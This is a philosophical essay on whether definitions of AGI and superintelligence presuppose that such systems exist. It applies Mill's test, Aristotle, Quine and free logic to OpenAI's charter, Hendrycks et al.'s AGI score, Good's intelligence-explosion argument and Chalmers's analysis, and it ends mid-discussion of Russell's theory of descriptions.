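# Do definitions of AGI and superintelligence assume that such things exist?

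## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and what a definition can assume

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all of them. Exact definitions differ, and both terms now appear in research papers, company charters, expert surveys, contracts and government strategies. Suppose a researcher asks a forecaster in a survey what year AGI will arrive, and the forecaster thinks it never will. She understands the question and may accept the researcher's definition of AGI word for word. But any year she gives will misrepresent her view, and if she leaves the answer blank, the researcher may think she has no opinion.

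She has trouble with the question because it involves more than the meaning of a word. A definition can simply explain how people use a term. It can also carry an existence assumption, which is a claim, stated or implied, that something fits the term. Do "AGI" and "superintelligence" carry such an assumption when people use them in definitions, forecasts, surveys and policy documents?

### Three definitions

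OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition compares systems with humans on paid work, so it does not matter how a system operates inside or how well it does things that nobody pays for.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition later writers have largely kept. He leaves open whether it is conscious and what it runs on, which could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and, although they can do things no single person can, they do badly at some things any person can do, such as holding a conversation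 in real time. Bostrom separately forecasts when superintelligence might arrive. He estimates the brain's computing power at between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, asks how soon computers will match it, and argues for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. Even an error of a factor of a thousand in his estimate of the brain's computing power would change the forecast date but not the definition.

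The most detailed of the three is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which counts an AI system as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper divides these into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, based on a standard psychological model of human cognition. Each ability counts for 10% of a score, and 100% signifies AGI. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%. Its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%, with zero for the long-term storage of new memories. The paper therefore defines AGI while reporting that neither model meets the definition, and it considers a full score unlikely within the following year.

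### The word, the concept and the thing

It is easy to confuse the word "AGI", the concept that a definition attaches to it, and the thing the word stands for, if there is one. Philosophers call that thing the referent. *On What There Is* (Quine, 1948) shows how the confusion arises. Nobody mistakes the Parthenon for the idea of the Parthenon, since one is a visible building and the other is in people's heads. But when people can't find Pegasus, the winged horse of Greek myth, they suggest that Pegasus is an idea in the mind. Someone who denies that Pegasus exists isn't denying that people have the idea. Similarly, a forecaster who says AGI will never exist can accept that the concept exists and that companies spend a great deal of money on AGI.

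The term "AGI" can also express several concepts. Elsewhere, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or money. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had once considered a third measure, the ability to generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. A machine could fit one of these concepts and not another. For example, a machine that outperformed people at most paid work but could not retain a new fact from one day to the next would be AGI by OpenAI's charter, yet fall short of 100% on the ten-ability score.

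Two phrases with different meanings can also name the same thing. Quine borrows the example of "Morning Star" and "Evening Star", which turned out to be the same planet. Somebody had to observe the sky to learn this, because it couldn't be worked out from the meanings alone. Two rival definitions of AGI might likewise fit the same systems, but only observing actual systems could establish that.

### Kinds of definition

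The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) traces the distinction between nominal and real definitions to John Locke. A nominal definition explains what a word means, for example that "gold" means a yellow, heavy, malleable metal. A real definition explains what the thing itself is, and a chemist has to examine some gold to find it. Nobody has an undisputed specimen of AGI to examine, so current definitions are nominal, or at least have to start out that way. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by studying humans, whom they call the only existing example of general intelligence.

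Nominal definitions come in several kinds, and the kind determines what counts as an objection. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning that need not match earlier use. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", a word invented to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, so nobody can object that raimexes are really something else. OpenAI's charter puts its definition of AGI in the form of a stipulation by introducing it with "by which we mean".

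A descriptive definition also states a word's meaning, but it has to match how people already use the word. Philosophers who define "know", for example, accept that a clear mismatch with ordinary usage counts against their definition. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* gives a descriptive definition of "AGI" as, at its simplest, shorthand for a machine that equals or surpasses humans in intelligence.

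Such a definition is harder to test when the word may apply to nothing. The weakest test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a definition should have no actual counterexamples. If no AGI system exists yet, "AGI is a perpetual motion machine" passes this test, because no machine of either kind exists to serve as a counterexample. To reject this absurd definition, a critic has to consider machines that are merely possible or appeal directly to the meaning of the word. Disputes over the right definition of AGI therefore tend to rely on imagined cases.

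Explicative definitions lie between the other two. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that keeps only the uses that matter. Set theorists, for example, define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Hardly anyone meant this when they spoke of pairs, but the definition preserves the one fact mathematicians need, that two pairs are identical exactly when their first members match and their second members match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap wanted an explication to be exact, similar enough to the old concept, fruitful for further inquiry and, less importantly, simple. He allowed it to overturn even clear cases, as biologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish.

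*A Definition of AGI* is an explication in this sense. It starts from an informal idea and makes it measurable, and it concedes that some of its choices, such as the equal weights, could reasonably have been different. It is therefore open to Peter Strawson's objection to Carnap, that replacing a concept changes the subject rather than solving the original problem. A person who wanted to know whether a machine has general intelligence may feel that a score on ten groups of tests answers some other question. Carnap replied that the original question is often too confused to answer until someone makes it more precise.

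These kinds of definition overlap, and a stipulation may agree with ordinary use. Each connects a word with a description. Whether anything fits that description is a separate question, and people can make stronger or weaker assumptions about it.

### Four strengths of existence assumption

The weakest assumption a definition can make is that its description makes sense, and the strongest is that something fits that description today. Most of the examples below are standard ones from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* (2006).

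| Strength | What it assumes | An example that falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | The description does not contradict itself | A round square |
| Possible | Something could fit the description | A perpetual motion machine, which anyone can describe but which the laws of physics rule out |
| Will exist | Something fits it now or will at some time | A golden mountain, which nothing forbids and nobody expects |
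| Exists now | Something already fits it | A bridge that opens next year |

Each strength includes the ones above it in the table, because whatever exists now is possible, and whatever is possible has a coherent description. A person can accept one strength without accepting those below it, so the forecaster's "never" could reflect any of three views. She may think that the idea of general intelligence is muddled, that the idea is clear but no machine could have general intelligence, or that a machine could have it but nobody will ever build one. These views call for quite different arguments in reply.

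People can also make the strongest assumption, that the thing exists, and be wrong even though their definition is good. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier postulated a planet between Mercury and the Sun, which was named Vulcan. No such planet exists, but the description was clear enough for astronomers to search for a match and conclude that there was none.

A definition of AGI can be written in the form "for any x, x is an AGI system if and only if x has properties P." If nothing has those properties, both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every x, so the definition still holds. A person can therefore accept the definition and also claim, without contradiction, that no AGI system exists, that nobody will ever make one, or that physics rules it out.

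A definition can be intelligible even if it contradicts itself, so someone can define a term while denying that the concept is coherent. In one of the sample definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, x is a G if x is greater than 3 and less than 10. If the numbers are changed so that a G has to be greater than 10 and less than 3, anyone can still apply the definition to any number and find that it is not a G.

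Quine argues that a contradictory phrase can have a meaning, though some philosophers have held that it can't. His example is an imaginary round square cupola on a college roof, and he gives two reasons. First, mathematicians often prove a claim by supposing the opposite and deriving an absurdity, which they couldn't do if the supposition meant nothing. The proof that there is no largest prime number works this way. Second, work by the logician Alonzo Church implies that no general test can tell which descriptions contradict themselves. If contradictions were meaningless, there could be no general test of whether a phrase had a meaning either. Ordinary usage also supports Quine, since people say "there are no round squares" and others understand them and agree.

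People disagree about whether AGI exists. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". By 2024, some computer scientists were arguing that large language models already had it.

### Survey questions, forecasting questions and resolution criteria

Forecasts about AGI mostly reach the public through survey questions and forecasting questions. In a survey, a researcher asks people what they believe and reports the answers. Nobody has to decide afterwards who was right, so respondents can interpret the key words differently, and the researcher may never find out. A forecasting question, such as those on the website Metaculus, asks for the probability or date of an event, and somebody must eventually declare what happened. The rules for deciding this are called resolution criteria. Metaculus' *Question Template*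 lists them separately from the title and background, along with the sources that will be used to resolve the question and optional fine print.

Ordinary words cause trouble when someone has to settle a question with them. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", about the driverless taxi company. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what counted as a restaurant, or as selling something "regularly", and an arbiter had to resolve the dispute. "AGI" is less clear than any of these terms, and the guide *Best practices for question writing* uses it as an example of ambiguity.

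The usual solution is to keep the familiar word in a forecasting question's title and list observable conditions in its criteria. Something might then fit the title but not the criteria, or the reverse. To guard against this, Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to make the title match the conditions, and a Metaculus checklist has moderators ask whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria.

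The form of the question matters too, even when the definition is the same. A forecaster who expects no AGI can give a very low probability that a system will meet certain conditions before 2040. If the question is when a system will meet them, she can answer only if "never" is allowed.

### What depends on the answer

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI first. It suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Any estimate of that chance will depend on which definition of AGI the estimator uses and whether they think anything can satisfy it. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the company's AGI mission to 2018 and reports that AGI gets less emphasis in the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published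 in 2026.

An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft went further and required a decision on whether AGI existed. According to Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be*, Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had been reached. Governments first have the difficulty of choosing a definition. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that different definitions could change how policies that mention AGI apply, and Pei Wang, also a computer scientist, thought it impossible to write one regulation that fits every definition.

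## Mill's test: a definition and a separate claim of existence

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that the wording of a definition alone can't show whether it assumes that the thing defined exists. Two definitions can have the same grammar while only one of them carries a claim that something exists. If he is right, a lawyer or survey designer can't tell whether a text assumes that AGI exists just by reading its definition closely. Mill also proposed a way to separate the claim of existence from the definition.

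Mill was attacking the distinction between nominal definitions of words and real definitions of things. He associated it with most of the Aristotelian logicians, and had first attacked it in January 1828, in a review of Richard Whately's textbook *Logic*. He complained that nobody who believed in definitions of things had found a way to tell them apart from other statements about the same things. Describing a thing's nature doesn't set a definition apart, he argued, because no definition describes all of that nature and every statement about the thing's qualities describes some of it. For example, "Gold conducts electricity" describes part of gold's nature, but nobody offers it as the definition of gold.

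Mill held that all definitions are of names. Sometimes a person who defines a name also implies that a corresponding thing exists. Mill called this extra claim a postulate, and thought that people who spoke of defining things had mistaken a definition plus a postulate for a special kind of definition.

### The centaur and the triangle

Mill compared two sentences that have the same form. One says that a centaur is an animal with a man's upper parts and a horse's lower parts, and the other that a triangle is a figure with three straight sides. He replaced "is" with "means" in each to find the hidden claim that the thing defined exists.

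"A centaur is an animal with a man's upper parts and a horse's lower parts" can be reworded as "'centaur' means an animal with a man's upper parts and a horse's lower parts" without losing anything, because nobody took the original for a report about living animals. But "a triangle is a figure with three straight sides" becomes weaker when reworded as "'triangle' means a figure with three straight sides." Geometers use the original to prove facts about triangles, such as that their angles add up to two right angles, and nobody can prove a fact about figures from a decision about how to use a word.

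Mill therefore split the triangle's definition into two statements:

- There may exist a figure with three straight lines as its boundary.
- People may call such a figure a triangle.

The claim that the figure may exist is true or false, and a geometer can reason from it. Mill thinks the statement about the figure's name is neither, and can only agree or disagree with how people speak.

The test depends on the judgment of whoever applies it. A reader has to know how people use a sentence before she can say whether it loses any meaning when "is" becomes "means". That is easy for triangles, since a whole science reasons about them. With a newer word, two readers may disagree about whether the meaning has changed, and the test will show where they disagree without settling the matter.

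Mill postulates only that the figure "may exist". Among the four strengths of existence assumption, this is the claim that something could fit the description. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he describes the postulate as affirming "the real existence of Things" with the defined attributes, which is the claim that something already fits. The difference hardly matters in geometry, where a person who can draw a figure can simply draw it. But it matters a great deal for machines, because a proof that an AGI system is possible would not establish that anyone will build one. Anyone who applies Mill's test to "AGI" therefore has to ask whether there is a postulate and how strong it is.

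### A proof without the word "circle"

Mill used a proof from Euclid to find out which of the two statements a geometer relies on. Like the triangle's definition, the circle's divides into a postulate that a figure may exist whose boundary is everywhere the same distance from a point inside it, and a definition proper, that any such figure is a circle.

The proof begins with an instruction to draw the circle BCD around the centre A. The geometer later infers that the lines BA and CA are equal, because both are radii. Mill rewrote the instruction without the word "circle", as an instruction to draw a closed line through B with every point the same distance from A. The proof is longer, but it still shows that BA equals CA. If nobody could draw such a line, the geometer would have to stop at the first step, whatever the figure was called. Mill concluded that geometry could lose every definition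 in Euclid and be just as certain, so long as it kept the postulates.

Mill thought that Thomas Hobbes had missed this. Hobbes agreed that a definition only states the meaning of a name, yet he still treated definitions as the starting points of all science. That would make every scientific truth a consequence of people's arbitrary choices about words. Some defenders of the idea added the condition that the definitions must suit things that actually exist. Mill replied that the conclusion is then supported by the existence of those things, not by the definition.

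Mill admitted that no physical circle has exactly equal radii, so the postulate isn't strictly true. He replied that enough of it is true to support the part of the conclusion that is true. Other philosophers said instead that geometry defines ideas, such as the idea of a line with length but no breadth. Mill doubted that anyone could form that idea. He thought people look at a long object and attend only to its length. Even if they could form the idea, the claim that it exists would still be a postulate about a matter of fact.

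Some definitions of AGI are ideal in much the same way. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* defines it as a machine that can do any cognitive task at least as well as any human. On a strict reading, a machine would not qualify if one person could beat it at a single obscure puzzle. A machine that fell short by so little would presumably affect the world in much the same way as one that met the definition exactly. So the prediction that nothing will ever satisfy such a definition may be as harmless as the observation that there are no perfect circles. Whether someone who makes that prediction disagrees with anybody depends on how close she thinks a machine could come.

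### The dragon

If definitions could serve as premises about the world, a true definition would sometimes lead to a false conclusion. Mill showed this with the example of a dragon, defined as a serpent that breathes flame. The table gives four wordings of his argument.

| Wording | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A dragon is a thing that breathes flame. A dragon is a serpent. | Some serpents breathe flame. False. |
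| With existence stated | A dragon is a really existing thing that breathes flame. A dragon is a really existing serpent. Both false. | Some serpents breathe flame. False. |
| With "means" for "is" | "Dragon" is a word meaning a thing that breathes flame. "Dragon" is a word meaning a serpent. Both true. | Some word that means a serpent also means a thing that breathes flame. True. |
| About ideas | The idea of a dragon is an idea of a thing that breathes flame. It is also an idea of a serpent. Both true. | Some idea of a serpent is an idea of a thing that breathes flame. True. |

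Anybody who knows the word "dragon" will grant the premises in the ordinary wording, because they only spell out the definition. The logic of Mill's day counted the argument as valid, so true premises should have guaranteed a true conclusion, but no serpent breathes flame. Mill inferred that the premises rested on the speaker's unstated assumption that dragons exist, as in the second row, and not on the definition. That assumption is false, so it can lead to a false conclusion. The definition supports only the conclusion about words. The conclusion about ideas is also true, but it relies on the fact that people have an idea of a dragon.

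An anonymous writer in the *British Quarterly Review* objected in August 1846 that the argument depends on what "serpent" means. If the word covers both real and imaginary serpents, the conclusion is true, because some imaginary serpents breathe flame. If it covers only real ones, the premise that a dragon is a serpent is false. The reviewer thought that either way Mill had not found an argument with true premises and a false conclusion.

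Mill answered both halves of the objection. He wrote that an imaginary creature can't breathe flame, and that saying it does implies it is real. If "serpent" includes imaginary serpents, the argument has to start from the premise that people imagine dragons as breathing flame. It then shows that there are serpents which people imagine as breathing flame. That conclusion is true, but the premise reports what people imagine and is not part of a definition. If "serpent" covers only real serpents, Mill agreed that "a dragon is a serpent" is false as a statement of fact, though still correct as part of the definition. Because the conclusion is then false, one of its premises must be false, so the argument must be using the statement of fact.

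Logicians today count "every dragon is a serpent" as true when there are no dragons, but they require a further premise, that at least one dragon exists, to infer "some serpents breathe flame". This weakens Mill's argument, because it isn't absurd for invalid reasoning to lead from true premises to a false conclusion. His distinction still holds, however, since the missing premise is the one he called a postulate.

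The reply to the reviewer also applies to sentences about AI. "An AGI system learns any job a person can learn" could be part of a definition, a report of what people imagine, or a claim that some machine does this. Accepting it as a definition does not commit a reader to the claim that such a machine exists.

### Aristotle's goat-stag

Aristotle made a similar distinction more than two thousand years earlier in *Posterior Analytics*, his treatise on scientific proof. He wrote that one can know what the phrase "goat-stag" signifies but not what a goat-stag is, because nobody knows the nature of something that does not exist. On his account, knowing what a human being is also requires knowing that human beings exist.

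Aristotle held that a definition doesn't prove that the thing defined exists, and that its existence needs a separate proof. Someone who has the usual formula for a circle can still ask why such a thing should exist, or why the formula doesn't define mountain copper instead. He added that a definition doesn't even guarantee that the thing defined "can exist". Mill's "may exist" means the same as "can exist", so he and Aristotle agree that this claim is an addition to the definition and needs its own justification. Modern logicians similarly require a proof that a thing exists before someone introduces a name for that single thing.

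Aristotle and Mill disagree about what counts as a definition. Aristotle considered the idea that a definition is just a set of words signifying what a name signifies, and found it strange that people could then define what does not exist. Mill accepted this consequence and held that the definition of a dragon was perfectly correct. On Aristotle's stricter usage, nobody can define AGI in the full sense until there is an AGI system to study, and anyone who tries is only explaining a word, which Mill would say is all that any definition does.

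In a doctoral thesis at McMaster University, Elsby points out that Aristotle's non-existent things include things that no longer exist or do not exist yet, constructions of the mind such as the goat-stag, and things that are impossible. Comparing AGI with a goat-stag therefore suggests that AGI is a construction of the mind that matches nothing in the world, which is a stronger claim than that nobody has built it.

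### Whether "AGI" already names something real

Mill explained why a definition of a circle suggests that circles exist, while a definition of a dragon in the same form need not suggest that dragons do. When someone defines a name "already known to be a name of really existing objects", he wrote, listeners always get the impression that the definition includes a claim of existence. People already know that there are round things, so the definition of a circle gives them this impression.

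The impression that a definition of "AGI" gives depends on what its audience believes. A researcher who thinks no current system qualifies will read the definition roughly as she reads the dragon's. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for such readers when they defined AGI and reported that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both fell short. The computer scientists who argued by 2024 that large language models already had general intelligence believe that the name applies to systems they use every day. For them, a definition of AGI describes something familiar, and they can check it against those systems. They may be mistaken about the systems, in which case they don't strictly *know* that the name has real objects, but their belief is enough to create the impression.

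It is harder to tell how people who follow the subject only in the news understand "artificial general intelligence". They know "artificial intelligence" as a name for products on their phones, so they might reasonably suppose that AGI is another kind of product. This is a guess that a survey could test.

Vinding's phrase "refers to a machine" sounds as though such a machine exists. But the sentence explains the term equally well with "means" in place of "refers to", so by Mill's test it is a plain definition. Vinding also reports that people often consider AGI the "holy grail" of AI research, which suggests they are looking for it and haven't found it. People who spend their careers looking for something usually believe at least that it could exist, so more people in the field probably take the word to imply that AGI is possible than that it already exists.

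Mill also asked other questions about disputed general words, including whether the people who use such a word have any common quality in mind. His test doesn't answer these questions, because a postulate that "such a thing may exist" is only as clear as the description of the thing.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The best-known argument that begins from a definition of superintelligence is by the statistician I. J. Good. In an IBM lecture, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had argued that once somebody designs a machine that is "good enough", it can set to work designing a better one. At that point an "explosion" would occur and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, replaced "good enough" with a defined term. His argument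 runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is the definition.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
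5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition begins "Let an ultraintelligent machine be defined as", so replacing "is" with "means" changes nothing, as with the centaur. A reader who overlooks this can repeat the dragon argument almost word for word: an ultraintelligent machine is a machine; an ultraintelligent machine outdoes every human at designing machines; therefore some machine outdoes every human at designing machines. That conclusion was false in 1965, although the premises were as correct then as they are now.

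The definition and the remark about design together imply that if something is an ultraintelligent machine, it can outdo every human at designing machines. This conditional, ∀x (Ux → Dx), does not imply that such a machine exists, ∃x Ux. It was true when Good wrote it and would still be true if nobody ever built an ultraintelligent machine.

Most of Good's wording does not imply that the machine exists. He writes that it "could" design better ones and that there "would then" be an explosion. But his sentence about the last invention uses "is", and by itself it reads as if the machine already existed. Its proviso about docility is also easy to leave out when quoting. The science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) includes it when he quotes Good in *Technological Singularity*, but the philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ends the quotation just before it.

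The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. This is also not a prediction that anyone will build one, since a patient's survival can depend on a drug that nobody will ever make.

Good's definition also requires more than his argument needs. A machine that designed machines better than any human but wrote poetry badly would not be ultraintelligent, yet it would support everything he infers about design. One can replace the term throughout with "a machine better than any human at designing machines", much as Mill deleted "circle". Chalmers does something close to this for readers who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. His alternative starts from any capacity, perhaps programming ability, that helps a system create systems with more of it. He must then show that the capacity goes along with others that people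 care about, such as reasoning. Even without the word "intelligence", the argument depends on the claim that people can build a system with more of the capacity than they have.

### What a prediction adds

Chalmers makes the missing premise explicit. He uses "AI+" for artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he places at least as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. The short version of his argument has two premises: there will be AI+, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. It follows that there will be AI++. Good's reasoning supports the second premise, but Chalmers writes that the first needs independent support.

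Chalmers supports the postulate with arguments about brains, evolution and engineering. He argues that if the brain is a machine and people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, there will be human-level AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. An opponent might reply that the brain is more than a machine, or that evolution needed enormous luck. Someone could make either reply while accepting all of Chalmers's definitions, because both replies concern the postulate.

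Chalmers also has to show that human-level AI would lead to more intelligent AI. That depends on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Brain simulation isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a better simulation is only a more faithful copy of the brain. Chalmers thinks machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, and that simulated brains would at least help people find a method that is.

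Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separate the two claims more simply. They write that humans "may create" human-level AI this century and that shortly afterwards "we may see" an intelligence explosion (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012). A reader can accept either statement and doubt the other.

### A better machine at each step

Even if somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine, Good's definition does not imply that an intelligence explosion would follow. Let *h* be the intelligence of the best machine that people could ever design, and suppose people design an ultraintelligent machine, A. Its intelligence is at most *h*. Since A outdoes people at design, it can design a machine, B, with an intelligence above *h*, and so above A's own. B also outdoes people at design, so it too can design a machine with an intelligence above *h*, but B's own intelligence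 is already above *h*. Good's definition compares the machine with people, so it doesn't guarantee that B can design a machine more intelligent than itself.

This reasoning takes "outdoing people at design" to mean designing more intelligent machines, rather than equally intelligent ones faster or more cheaply. On that reading, the claim that somebody will build even one ultraintelligent machine implies that people can't already design the most intelligent machine that physics allows. If they could, no machine could outdo them, and nothing could fit Good's definition.

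To extend the argument beyond B, Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. If B is significantly more intelligent than A, then B can design something significantly more intelligent than anything A can design. Since A designed B, B can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to B's successor and to every machine after it.

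He lists several ways in which it might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would then be better than the last, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level. With a steady 10% gain, the 49th generation would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. An explosion therefore requires both that a better machine is possible at each step and that the improvements stay large enough.

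Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out endless growth. He needs only enough steps to reach superintelligence, and he sees little reason to think that evolution stopped near the limit. Diminishing returns worry him more. He answers that small differences in design ability among people seem to have large effects, since Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could not. The example suggests that extra ability can produce a large gain once, but the argument depends on whether the gains shrink from one generation of designers to the next, which the example doesn't show.

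Later writers also separate this question from whether the first machine arrives. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, identifies the central issue in Good's thesis as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", roughly what a system gains by using more computing power or better algorithms to improve itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses how far AI could keep improving separately from current trends, under its own heading.

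### How probable Good thought the machine was

Good predicted, separately from his definition, that somebody would build his machine. He thought it "more probable than not" that this would happen within the twentieth century and that the machine would be the last invention people need make, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion.'" Vinge quotes the definition and this estimate in a single block, with an ellipsis for the text he cut between them, so a quick reader could easily mistake the estimate for the conclusion of the argument.

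The estimate covers two events together, so it equals the probability that somebody builds the machine multiplied by the probability that, if built, it is the last necessary invention. Both probabilities must exceed one half for their product to exceed one half. A reader who finds Good's reasoning about design persuasive might set the second at 0.8. To agree with him, she must still put the probability of construction above 0.625, and she can't estimate that probability from the definition. Good believed that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain, of human thought, or of both.

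The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. This counts against Good's optimism about building one, though a single miss doesn't prove that a probability just over one half was unreasonable. It doesn't count against his definition, or against the conditional claim about what such a machine could do, which nobody could test without one.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might never arrive, noting that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of the day could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. But he also wrote that if the "technological Singularity", the runaway change that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, can happen, it will. He thus moves from the claim that something could fit a description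 to the claim that something will. His reason is that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a government that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

That reason is a claim about how governments and companies behave, and Chalmers is less sure of it. He says that people might lose the desire to build such systems as an intelligence explosion draws closer, or might prevent others from building them, and that the systems themselves might choose not to create successors. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, and that these motivational obstacles were the most likely to prevent an explosion.

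## What names, descriptions and questions take for granted

Mill relied on readers' sense of language to detect a claim of existence hidden in a definition. Modern logicians instead use a rule called conservativeness, which means that adding a definition to a language shouldn't let anyone prove anything in the old vocabulary that they couldn't prove before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the moon, since nobody should be able to establish new facts about the moon by stipulating what a word means.

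A stricter version of the rule, which concerns situations instead of proofs, forbids definitions that rule out any situation the old language allowed. People could describe a world without AGI systems before anyone coined the term, so a definition of "AGI" that made such a world impossible would break the rule.

### Predicates, names and dates

"x is an AGI system" is a predicate, which can be true of any number of things, including none. Logicians define a predicate *H* in the form *H*(x) =<sub>df</sub> φ(x), where φ is a description that uses only terms already in the language. They don't have to prove that anything satisfies φ, because either way the definition doesn't change whether any sentence without *H* is true.

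A name is harder to introduce. Suppose a researcher wants to call the first AGI system "Ada", and let ψ(x) be the description "x is an AGI system and every other AGI system comes later". She defines the name by a = x =<sub>df</sub> ψ(x), which means that Ada is x exactly when x satisfies the description. In classical logic, the standard system, every name stands for something, so she can now argue as follows:

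1. Ada is Ada: a = a.
2. Something is therefore Ada: ∃x (a = x).
3. By the definition, something therefore satisfies the description: ∃x ψ(x).

The last line doesn't contain the new name, but it means that there is a first AGI system, now or at some other time. If she couldn't prove this before, she has derived it from the definition, which violates conservativeness. She could also prove that at most one thing fits the description, because anything that fits it would be Ada. In classical logic, she can therefore introduce the name only after proving that exactly one thing fits.

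Whether a definition is acceptable depends on what people can already prove. A cautious logician would use "Ada" as a name for the first AGI system only with a proof that somebody will build a first one. Defining the term "AGI system" doesn't require that proof.

"The date AGI arrives" involves a function that would assign one date to each kind of thing, but it has no date to assign to a kind that never arrives. Division by zero raises the same problem in mathematics, because no number is the result. According to the encyclopedia, mathematicians can either treat talk of dividing by zero as improper or stipulate a result, such as zero, for cases that nobody cares about.

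There are two ways to handle arrival dates for things that may never arrive. One is to rule out mentioning the date AGI arrives until someone has established that it will arrive. The other is to stipulate a date for anything that never arrives, so a database could list 31 December 9999. Stipulating values makes some odd statements true. If dividing any number by zero gives zero, then three divided by zero equals two divided by zero. Similarly, if nobody ever builds AGI or a perpetual motion machine, the database will show them arriving on the same day. Entering "never" avoids this, but then the entry is not always a date.

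| Expression | Kind of expression | What classical logic requires first | What is required if names can be empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an AGI system" | Predicate | Nothing | Nothing |
| "The first AGI system", used as a name | Name | Proof that exactly one thing fits | Proof that at most one thing fits |
| "The date on which x arrives" | Function | Proof that every x has exactly one such date | Proof that no x has more than one |

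The last column describes free logic, in which a name need not stand for anything. *Definite Descriptions* (Kürbis 2026) discusses theories that build on Jaakko Hintikka's and Karel Lambert's work in free logic to analyse phrases such as "the first AGI system". In such a system, the researcher can't infer "something is Ada" from "Ada is Ada" without Mill's postulate, stated as a separate premise, that Ada exists. She can name the first AGI system years in advance, and anyone who doubts that there will be one can reject the premise and still use the name.

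Other systems are stricter than classical logic. Some logics of possibility and necessity require proof that the same object would satisfy the description in every possible situation. "The first AGI system" would fail this requirement even if somebody built one, because a different laboratory's system might have been first. Some versions of *type theory*, a family of formal systems in which every expression belongs to a type, restrict when a description can be introduced. In the version that *The King of France* (2013) considers, nobody may introduce the phrase "the king of France" before establishing that France has exactly one king. Until then, nobody can form a sentence about the king's hair, so no such sentence is true or false.

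### Russell and Strawson on the first AGI system

Most people who say "the first AGI system" have no proof that there will ever be one. The phrase is a definite description, which is supposed to pick out exactly one thing. Suppose someone predicts, "The first AGI system will be built in China", and nobody ever builds one. Philosophers disagree about whether the prediction was false.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, held that a definite description has no meaning by itself and only contributes to the meaning of a whole sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) breaks his analysis into three claims. Applied to the prediction, they are:

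- There is, at some time, a first AGI system.
- There is at most one.
- Whatever is a first AGI system will be built in China.

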